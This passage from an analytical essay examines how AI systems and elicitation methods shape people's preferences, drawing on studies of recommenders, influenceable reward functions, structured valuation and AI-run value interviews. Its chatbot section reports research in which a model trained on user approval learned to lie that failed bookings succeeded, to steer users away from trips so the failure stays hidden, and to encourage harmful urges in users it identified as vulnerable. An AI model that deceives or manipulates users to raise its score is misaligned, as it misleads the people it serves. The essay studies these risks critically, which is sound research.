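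An AI's influence can also carry over to new cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answers about a third of the time. Their initial judgments, made before they saw the AI's answer, also became more biased. These were judgments of fact with no personal stake, so they are better evidence of how people might learn a bias from an AI than of how they might acquire a preference.

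Persuasion by AI can last when it works through evidence. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction was still there two months later. Because the model gave people specific counter-evidence, the study doesn't show what two hours of neutral questions would do.

### What a neutral interviewer might change

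A neutral interviewer gives the person no arguments and no false record, but the interview could still change what she prefers, because she may have to work out a view to answer. In the corrected free-choice experiments, choosing alone changed people's ratings, which suggests that this could happen. Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour AI interviews, which are much longer than a choice between two holidays. But everyone in their study was interviewed, so it can't show whether some of the views the twins later predicted had formed during the interview.

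A survey given before an interview is itself a round of questions and may change people's views, so comparing answers from before and after can't isolate the interview's effect. To do that, researchers would need to give some people the interview and others an unrelated conversation of the same length, and survey only half of each group beforehand. Comparing the final answers of all four groups would separate the effect of the interview from the effect of the first survey. Surveying everyone again several months later would show whether either effect lasted.

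The largest shifts in these experiments came from false records and from one-sided AI suggestions, which moved the average answer by roughly an eighth of the scale. The shifts from false records about politics had faded by about half after a week, and those from false records about faces had disappeared after two weeks. Merely choosing or predicting has smaller effects, though some may last for years.

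None of these experiments followed people through months with a personal assistant that remembers their answers and refers back to them. Repetition could matter a lot. Suppose an assistant reminds the woman every week of a preference she never quite had. If each reminder moves her 12 points towards it and half of the total shift fades before the next one, the shift just after each reminder would be 12 points, then 18, then 21, and would level off at 24, twice the effect of a single reminder. She might instead get used to the reminders, or notice the mistake and correct it. Or the shift might stop fading once she acted on it, for example by telling her family she would wait for the $2,500.

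## AI systems that score better by changing preferences

An AI system can change what people want even if nobody designed it to. If developers score the system on how well it satisfies people's wants, it can score higher by leading people towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a man asks an AI travel assistant to plan a week's holiday. He is undecided between a beach resort, X, and a walking tour, Y. The assistant can arrange the resort well 90% of the time, but the tour only 60% of the time, because small guesthouses are hard to book. If it asks neutrally which he would like, half of the people in his position choose each. The share who end up satisfied is

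0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

If it asks whether he would rather relax by the sea or spend the week carrying a rucksack, 90% choose the resort, and the share is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87

Training on these scores will make the second question more common, because training favours whatever wording came before good scores. This happens even if the assistant has no plan to manipulate anyone. Everyone who picked the resort wanted it by then, so the records contain only sincere requests, and the assistant fulfilled more of them.

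If a share p of people choose the resort, the score is 0.6 + 0.3p. The 0.3 is how much better the assistant does at arranging the resort than the tour. Without that gap, it would gain nothing by leading people toward either one. To reach 0.87 with the neutral question, the assistant would have to arrange the tour well 84% of the time, and finding better guesthouses is much harder than changing a sentence.

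The score counts only whether people were satisfied. If a good tour would have been worth twice as much to them as a good resort, the average value falls from 1.05 with the neutral question (0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 2) to 0.93 with the leading one. One could defend the leading question on the grounds that the man had no preference and more people had a good holiday, but that defence depends on how much a tour is worth to people. If they decide this only when someone asks, their answers can't settle whether the defence succeeds.

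### Rewards that the system can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, so the system's actions can't change what counts as success.

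Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The chance of reaching a new world state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′ depends on the current s and θ and on the action a:

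T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change both the world and the standard the person will judge it by. For the travel assistant, s could be what it has booked, θ could be whether the man is undecided or wants one of the holidays, and a could include how it words the question.

This model alone doesn't settle what the system should maximise, because two reward functions can disagree about the same step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. He would score each step as follows:

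| Bob's views | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he later comes to like them. Over three steps, the best policy depends on which of his preferences count:

| Preferences that score each step | Never show them | Always show them | Better policy |
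|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: those he started with | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Current: those he has at that step | 30 | 100 | Always |
| Final: those he ends up with | 30 | 300 | Always |
| Natural: those he would have had without the system | 30 | −300 | Never |

Carroll and colleagues compare four other objectives. One uses Bob's current preferences but allows only policies that leave his views to develop as they would without the system, so the system does nothing. Under another, the system plans only one step ahead, which protects the original Bob, but it keeps showing theories to a Bob who already believes them. A third lets the developer choose which set of preferences is correct, and the result depends entirely on that choice.

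The last, the paper's own proposal, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it accepts any that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. Bob initially objects to every conspiracy theory, so this system also does nothing.

Leaving Bob alone seems right, but the same numbers also fit Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Every objective that leaves Bob alone also leaves Diana on the sofa. Scoring by current or final preferences would get Diana to exercise, but it would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

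Carroll and colleagues aren't sure that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some peace. But if the right answer differs between the two cases, no formula that uses only these numbers can get both right. The numbers omit important information, such as whether the system deceived Bob, but to include it, developers would have to identify everything that matters and get people to report it accurately.

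An AI system scored by people's initial preferences can still change them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates it, and then keeps encouraging him because only his initial preferences count. Such a system can also trap people in their initial preferences. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he changes his mind, it tries to change it back.

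Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. A recommender that maximises clicks over many visits roughly optimises for current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is closer to optimising for final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Training systems to look only a short way ahead removes some of the incentive. Making Bob a conspiracy theorist scores 0 over two steps, against 20 for doing nothing, and comes out ahead only at the third step. But a short horizon also keeps the system from accounting for long-term harm. Clickbait raises engagement at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks further ahead has more reason to avoid it. A short horizon wouldn't help the man planning his holiday either, because the leading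 question raises the system's score within one booking.

### Recommenders that move their users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users. The users began with similar tastes, which could drift towards whatever they expected to see more of. Users with certain other tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

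One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another maximised engagement over the long term. A third also aimed for long-term engagement but earned credit for choosing items that users would have valued with their initial tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows how valuable the items were by each standard:

| Preferences used to value the items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with the added credit |
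|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but close to zero when judged by the tastes users had started with. The third recommender avoided this problem but lost about 30% of the engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it might matter more to a company that earns money from each click.

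The third recommender did well on the measures it was trained to improve, as expected. The method also worked when the researchers had to estimate users' tastes from their past choices, which is more encouraging. They trained a model to predict how tastes would develop under a new recommender, and used it to train recommenders with and without the added credit. Based on users' true tastes, the three measures added up to 15.52 with the credit and 3.36 without it. But the model's estimate of the second total was 7.17, so a company relying on that estimate would have underestimated the damage.

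The researchers built the simulation so that changing tastes would raise the system's score, which means it can't show how often real recommenders do this. The method also needs a rule for how preferences lead to choices and, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, assumes that people have preferences to estimate.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbots can learn to influence people when they are trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now old model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, then collected new ones.

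Some simulated users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This resembles the leading question about the holiday, because the users had not made up their minds. But the researchers had set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better feedback, a setup the researchers admit is unrealistic.

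Other users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They gave bad feedback when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who then changes their mind never learns that the booking failed.

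In a third setting, users told the chatbot about harmful urges. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging those urges, but it learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. After this training, the chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

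The third setting is weaker evidence about changing preferences because the users already wanted to act on their urges. The smoking and booking cases are more relevant because the chatbot changed what users decided to do, although none of the experiments involved real people.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of Claude and finds that people sometimes give high ratings to conversations that could weaken their control over their own judgments. For example, Claude might make a value judgment for someone who requests one, without asking what matters to them. The researchers also tested a reward model by generating several responses and keeping the one it scored highest. The model sometimes favoured a disempowering response over a better alternative, but less strongly than users' ratings had suggested. Still, the researchers doubt that ordinary training with such a reward model would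 reliably reduce the problem.

Business interests can strengthen the incentive to change users' preferences. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) distinguishes a developer who lacks the competence to measure users' interests well from one who has a conflict of loyalty because its revenue depends on keeping their attention. The second developer profits when users come to want what its system can easily provide. Users can't easily detect this shift in their preferences, since each reply may look helpful on its own.

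*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to describe how a system's objectives become its users' preferences through long use. After several years with the travel assistant, the man might ask for a beach resort unprompted. A new assistant that learned from his bookings would classify him as a beach lover and serve him accordingly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to populations, where a system's recommendations affect the data later systems learn from and can make people's choices more alike.

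### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Developers sometimes have a reason to influence people's answers. A learning algorithm relies on an assumption about how people reach their answers, and it infers the wrong preferences if that assumption is false. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to fix this by changing how people answer rather than the algorithm.

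Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the path that has earned more points so far, but people may prefer the one with fewer mistakes.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. On one path it makes three moves towards the goal and has −3 points. On the other it makes three moves away from the goal to collect a coin and has −2. The second path has more points so far, but the first can finish with 44 points (50 − 6) and the second with at most 39 (50 + 1 − 12). If people choose the first path because it wastes no moves, an algorithm that assumes they count points so far will infer the wrong preferences.

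The researchers tried showing people the relevant number beside each path, teaching them to calculate it, and changing only the question. The first two methods brought answers much closer to whichever rule the researchers had chosen. Changing the question helped only with some rules in some settings. When participants learned a rule in one game and then judged paths in another, those taught to count points kept using the rule, but those taught to count mistakes didn't, perhaps because their rule was too tiring to apply.

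Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods don't change people's underlying reward function, only how people use it to answer. That is plausible in their experiments, because they had taught participants how many points each outcome was worth. But an annotator comparing two replies to a man cancelling his late father's phone contract has no list of points. If a developer trains her to put completeness before kindness, the training may give her a standard she didn't have.

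Answers can also fit an algorithm's assumptions better without helping it learn a better reward function. After participants learned to count the points earned so far, their answers matched that rule more closely, but the reward functions the algorithm learned from them performed comparatively poorly. The researchers could detect this because they knew the true points, but a developer who doesn't know what people value would see only the improved fit.

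### Governing how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and ask how developers and institutions should control that influence. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to long-term commitments and general values. Their model resembles the one with Bob and Diana, but it treats the person's beliefs separately and includes how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions. Developers and institutions should therefore control the wording of a question as well as the action that follows it.

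The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits. The travel assistant's leading question would pass most of them:

| Limit | What it requires | The leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't create too much conflict between layers of preference | Passes, unless a resort conflicts with something that matters more to him |
| Reflective endorsement | The person should approve of what happened by his later preferences | Passes if he comes to like resorts |
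| Bounded influence | Keep his preferences close to where a baseline policy would have taken them | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't make his factual beliefs less accurate | Passes if it doesn't mislead him about either holiday |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep his options open when his preferences are unclear | May fail, because it narrows his options too early |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as scoring by final preferences, because a system can satisfy it by making the man approve. Bounded influence targets the problem most directly, but its formula compares a person's average preferences under the system with those under the baseline. If a system were equally likely to make the man love resorts or love walking tours, his average preference would stay at undecided, and the formula would give an influence of zero.

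Kanwal and Tran also leave open how much influence to allow and what baseline to measure it against. They suggest that a human tutor might serve as the baseline for an AI tutor, and that a system may need to intervene more when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They admit that their approach can't determine the right outcome until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

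A company that profits from attention has an obvious conflict of interest in deciding how much its system may influence a person. The person herself seems a better choice, but how much influence she accepts may depend on how the system asks, and she may accept more after it has influenced her, so her consent needs some protection from the system.

### Preferences without influence

Measuring influence requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In their 2024 model, Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with a system that does nothing. This makes sense for Bob, who had views before the system showed him anything. It is harder to apply to the woman with the legal settlement, because without an assistant she would still have to answer someone's question. She would have to choose an option on the settlement form, while a finance company might ask her to name prices, and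 neither answer would show what she would want if nothing influenced her.

Random recommendations aren't neutral either. In the 2022 simulations, they moved users' tastes in roughly the opposite direction from the recommenders that maximised engagement. A random selection also still depends on what somebody chose to put in the catalogue.

How researchers measure preferences adds another difficulty. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever a leading method would learn from her in her present state. But a method based on choices and one based on prices could learn different functions from the same person on the same afternoon. The "natural" path of her preferences would then depend on the researchers' method, even if no AI system had influenced her.

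A baseline can still be used to measure the difference between two ways of treating people. The leading question makes 40 percentage points more people choose the resort than the neutral question does. That figure is useful even if the neutral question doesn't reveal what people wanted all along, and is misleading only if someone treats the neutral result as people's true preference.

Developers can also look for the incentive directly by retraining the travel assistant in a simulation where it arranges tours well 90% of the time and resorts only 60%, with nothing else changed. If it now leads people towards tours, its questions depend on what it can deliver easily. An honest travel agent might also recommend whichever holiday she could book more reliably, but she would tell the man the two success rates and let him decide how much they mattered.

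## Judging the way of asking instead of the answer

A travel agent who tells her customer the two success rates and lets him choose has treated him well, even if he had no preference before they spoke. This suggests that when a principal has no earlier answer for an agent to match, we can still judge the agent's fidelity by whether she asked in a way that let him form his own answer.

### Architects and archaeologists

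The idea comes partly from disputes over pollution. When a company damages a lake, US law can make it pay for the loss, and economists often estimate the loss by asking people how much they would pay for a cleaner lake. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argue that people may care strongly about a lake without having a dollar amount in mind.

As evidence they cite a 1979 study in which people said how many times worse a death from a given cause was than a standard loss to society. The standard loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, yet both groups gave nearly the same multiples. A death caused by alcohol, for example, averaged 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 in the second. People agreed about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values implied by their answers differed by a factor of about 100.

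Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers should think of themselves as architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering an existing one. Because preferences can be built badly, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, offer a "building code" of guidelines against common faults, and say the guidelines should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A survey that predicts what shoppers will buy should presumably reproduce the distractions of the shop, but one that helps a principal decide should leave them out.

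### A structured valuation of the two payments

Gregory and colleagues propose building a value in four steps. An analyst lists everything that matters to people and finds a measure for each item, has people score and weight the measures, adds up the results, and then checks how much the total changes when the scores and weights change. For a polluted lake, the analyst would consult several groups of affected people, such as environmentalists and local businesses. They might list scenic beauty and measure it partly by the number of dead fish per acre of beach. To turn the total into dollars, the analyst would use an item with a known price, such as a ton of fish lost to a fishery.

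The woman's assistant could follow similar steps for her settlement. She would spend the money on a holiday, so the rate of return on waiting can't decide for her. Suppose she says that three things matter:

| What matters to her | Measure | $1,600 in a year and a half | $2,500 in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long holiday | Nights away | 8 | 12 |
| Going with her mother | Chance her mother can still travel | 90% | 60% |
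| Putting the case behind her | Years until it closes | 1.5 | 5 |

The assistant can get the first two rows of figures from a travel agent and a doctor. Gregory and colleagues want to separate facts from values like this because people can say what matters to them without being experts.

On each measure, the worse figure scores 0 and the better one 100. The woman then compares the differences between the figures. She says that four extra nights matter twice as much as closing the case sooner, and that raising her mother's chance of coming from 60% to 90% matters three times as much. The weights are therefore 2 for the nights, 3 for her mother and 1 for the case:

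$1,600: (3 × 100 + 1 × 100) / 6 ≈ 67

$2,500: (2 × 100) / 6 ≈ 33

These answers imply that her mother's chance of coming matters one and a half times as much as the extra nights. To check, the assistant asks her to compare those two directly, and she says they matter equally. At least one of her three answers has to change:

| Answer she revises | Weights for nights, mother and case | $1,600 | $2,500 |
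|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother matters 1.5 times as much as the nights | 2, 3, 1 | 67 | 33 |
| The nights matter three times as much as the case | 3, 3, 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Her mother matters twice as much as the case | 2, 2, 1 | 60 | 40 |

The earlier payment wins whichever answer she revises. The later one would win only if the extra nights mattered more to her than the other two things together.

The list affects the result here more than the weights do. If the assistant had never asked who would travel with her, the later payment would have won 67 to 33. Adding up the scores also assumes that extra nights are worth the same with or without her mother. If she wants a long trip only when her mother comes, the assistant should go back to the list, because what she cares about may be their time together. Gregory and colleagues tell analysts to look for such connections, which can reveal something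 missing from the list.

They admit that their method, like every other, affects the values it elicits. Its advantage is that others can examine the record it leaves of what people considered and how much weight they gave it. Critics doubt that it suits every decision. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) points out that the method can be unhelpful when people can't imagine what an option would be like, and favours discovering values by choosing and experimenting, though the woman can't try both holidays. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that people's ethical values fit poorly with direct, unemotional questions. The assistant might learn more from a story about the woman's last trip with her mother than from a weight of 3.

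### Consent and domination

Doctors face the architect's problem whenever they ask a patient for consent. In *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (2006) describes consent as part of what distinguishes life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. If consent helps make that difference, it matters a great deal whether the patient's "yes" is her own.

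Slovic describes an earlier, unpublished paper by MacLean on shared decision-making, where the doctor informs and advises the patient, who has primary responsibility for the decision. Its defenders say that it respects the patient's autonomy and protects the doctor from the charge of imposing a treatment. MacLean replies that this defence fails if the patient forms her preference while the doctor is informing her, describing the options and asking for a decision, because the doctor has then helped to construct the preference that is supposed to authorise the treatment.

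MacLean wants doctors to do this consciously but without dominating the patient. He offers no simple rules, though he thinks the conversation has to be more involved and interactive than usual. The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination could make this demand more precise. For Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. A doctor who could get either answer by changing his wording would have this power even if he used it kindly, so the patient would need some check on him, such as a second doctor who explains the options independently.

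Levy (2012), in *Forced to be free?*, draws a different lesson from research on bias. He argues that constraining the consent procedure best promotes patients' autonomy, because poor reasoning can keep them from pursuing their most important goals. This works best when patients' goals are more settled than their choices. That was true of the people who filled in hypothetical directives, but less true of seriously ill patients, whose goals also changed depending on the form.

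Analysts who work for governments can have similar power. Gregory and colleagues suggest that when groups disagree about the value of a lake, analysts ask each group whether it would accept small changes that bring the totals closer. This might uncover real agreement, or it might pressure the groups into agreeing. Ascher and Steelman (2006), in *Valuation in the environmental policy process*, ask whether such expert valuation could replace democratic expression.

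### Five hundred interviews by a language model

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a structured elicitation method with an AI interviewer, which they call Moral Graph Elicitation. A sample of 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, considered how a chatbot should respond to difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The researchers wanted to turn the answers into a target for training AI models.

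They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and regards as part of living well. Someone looking for a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow some intimacy, but only the intimacy reflects a value in this sense.

Each participant answered questions from GPT-4 about what the chatbot should consider, and often about what they had paid attention to in their own choices. GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could correct. If the card closely matched an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead. This left 85 distinct values.

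To find out how the values relate to each other, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. One arrow about parenting runs from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. The moral graph has 100 arrows, each tied to a context such as advising someone in distress.

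The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, both judgments help D, whereas in a simple vote only the second would. The choice of rule affected the result. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes.

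About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position after seeing it beside one that others judged wiser and one they judged less wise. But people would also feel well represented if the interview had shaped their values and then described the result accurately. Many said they left with a better idea of what mattered to them, which could mean that they had discovered a value or that they had just formed one. The Swedish voters who defended altered answers show that people can accept a wrong record as their own.

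One published transcript shows how a chatbot interviewer can narrow an answer. A Christian participant objected that her card about helping users follow their religious beliefs should not apply to other religions, since encouraging those would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was about her personal values and wouldn't guide its conversations with everyone. It then asked again, this time only about conversations with her, and she said, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. But the cards were being combined into a single graph intended for training models that other people would use.

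The stories are also a problem, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. To find out how much, researchers could show half the participants a story about moving from discipline to curiosity and the other half the reverse. If most people in each half approved of their story, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

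Researchers could test the cards in a similar way. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their card after the system had merged similar ones. This would be stronger evidence that the cards represent people accurately if the same participants had rejected an equally polished card based on an interview with someone who disagreed with them.

### Thick models of value

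In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Lowe, Klingefjord and colleagues (2025) place the moral graph in a broader programme. They think preference rankings and plain text are both too loose a way to describe what people value. A ranking doesn't distinguish someone who scrolls through social media because she is addicted from someone who values the contact with friends. A slogan such as "Family Values" might express a concern for children or only loyalty to a political group.

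They propose thick models of value, which take a stance on what counts as a value without dictating which values people should hold, much as grammar constrains sentences but not opinions. A model could do this in four ways:

- limit values to a certain format or subject, as the values cards do
- require a link to real practices or moral situations
- check that a value remains useful from many points of view
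- accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission

A thick model might help the woman's assistant see that she wants time with her mother and cares about the number of nights only because of it. If that is true of her, it could resolve her conflict. But if she values time with her mother and the length of the trip separately, she still has to weigh one against the other.

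Edelman and colleagues say this work is still mostly theoretical. They also warn that when values emerge from long conversations with AI, a user's satisfaction may reflect either good elicitation or subtle manipulation, "with no clear way to tell the difference". Their warning is about systems that store values as plain text, but it applies to the moral graph too, since a language model conducted the interviews and wrote the cards.

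### Six requirements for a fair procedure

Together with the experiments on how people form preferences, these proposals suggest six requirements. For the settlement, they might look like this:

| Requirement | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Several ways of answering | Have her choose between the payments and also price each one |
| Balanced order | Start with the wait on one day and with the money on another |
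| Disclosed framing | Tell her beforehand that choosing tends to favour the $1,600 and pricing the $2,500 |
| A real option to have no view | Accept "I don't know" and explain what will happen if she says it |
| A chance to revise | Show her where her answers conflict before filing the form |
| No gain from any answer | Take no commission on either payment |

The strongest case is for using several ways of answering. The reversals with bets and clean air would have stayed hidden if researchers had asked only one kind of question. *Making Better Decisions* (Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, 2005) describes the same problem in medicine. Patients can rate a state of health on a scale from death to perfect health, or say how much risk they would accept to be cured. Both methods are meant to measure the same preference, but they often lead to different treatment recommendations, and using both reveals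 this conflict without resolving it.

The evidence for balancing the order comes mainly from query theory experiments, though preference reversals remained when Grether and Plott controlled for the order of the tasks. In a group, half can start with the wait and half with the money, so the effects may cancel out in the average. But a single principal has to go through both orders, and the first may influence the second.

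Disclosure helps somewhat if it comes early. Warning people beforehand weakened the defaults' effect in hypothetical directives, but telling Halpern's patients afterwards changed almost nothing.

Offering people a way to say they have no view reduces empty answers, as the survey about a fictitious law showed. It can also protect people who have a firm reason not to answer. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* distinguishes difficult trade-offs, where help may be useful, from taboo ones, where others must respect a refusal. In one air-quality study cited by Gregory and colleagues, 35% of people gave no price or a price of zero but reported on other scales that they strongly valued the improvement, so an analyst would have been wrong to read their answers as indifference.

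The evidence on revision is mixed. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums in which members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. Their intuitive judgments often conflicted with the results of a structured valuation, and they were eager to resolve the conflicts. Halpern's patients, by contrast, rarely revised their answers when given the chance. This difference may be partly because the German participants could see two of their own judgments in conflict, while the patients had only one set of answers.

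Support for the last requirement is less direct. Simulated recommenders and chatbots learned to steer users when doing so raised their scores, but those experiments involved no real people. Researchers could pay some human advisers a commission and others a fixed fee, then compare their questions. But removing the commission wouldn't make the questions neutral, since even randomly assigned directive forms changed what patients wrote.

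### Who approves the procedure

People's approval of these requirements can't easily justify them, because that approval is also an answer to a question and may depend on how the question was asked. After scoring her payments carefully, the woman might say that careful scoring is the right way to decide. If she were asked for a quick reaction, she might find it absurd to put a number on a holiday with her mother and prefer to go with her first impulse. In each case she would endorse the method she had just used. Asking her how she wants to choose between the methods raises the same problem, because that question also needs a method. If her constructed answers can't settle which payment she wants, it is hard to see why a constructed answer about procedures should have more authority.

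One reply is that people's views about procedures may be more settled than their views about the options. The woman might have no firm ranking of the payments but object to an assistant that hides a commission, however the question is worded. An agent can test this by asking about the procedure in several ways and relying only on the answers that stay the same. The moral graph study didn't include this test, so its 89% approval figure doesn't establish whether approval was that stable. Even stable approval will probably rule out bad procedures without picking one good one. Two assistants could meet all six requirements, use different lists of what matters and file for different payments.

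It also helps that some faults don't depend on anyone's approval. A commission gives the assistant a reason to steer the woman whether or not she minds. Researchers don't need to ask what people think of the procedure to measure how much question order changes an answer. But someone still has to decide which changes count as faults. If the woman switches payments after talking about her mother, the assistant could call it an order effect or say she has remembered something important. Edelman and colleagues would take a stance on what a value is and defend it with reasons. That ends the regress, but it gives some authority to whoever takes the stance. The Christian participant might reasonably reject a format that turned her claim about other religions into a preference about her own conversations.

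The regress also applies to the other standards. An agent that follows its principal's latest answer needs a reason to trust that answer over her earlier ones, and an agent that corrects her mistakes needs a reason for its view of what counts as a mistake. If every such reason had to rest on her approval, neither standard could be justified. The objection is therefore no reason to return to either standard, but it does mean that whoever designs a procedure has to justify it by more than the satisfaction of the people who went through it.
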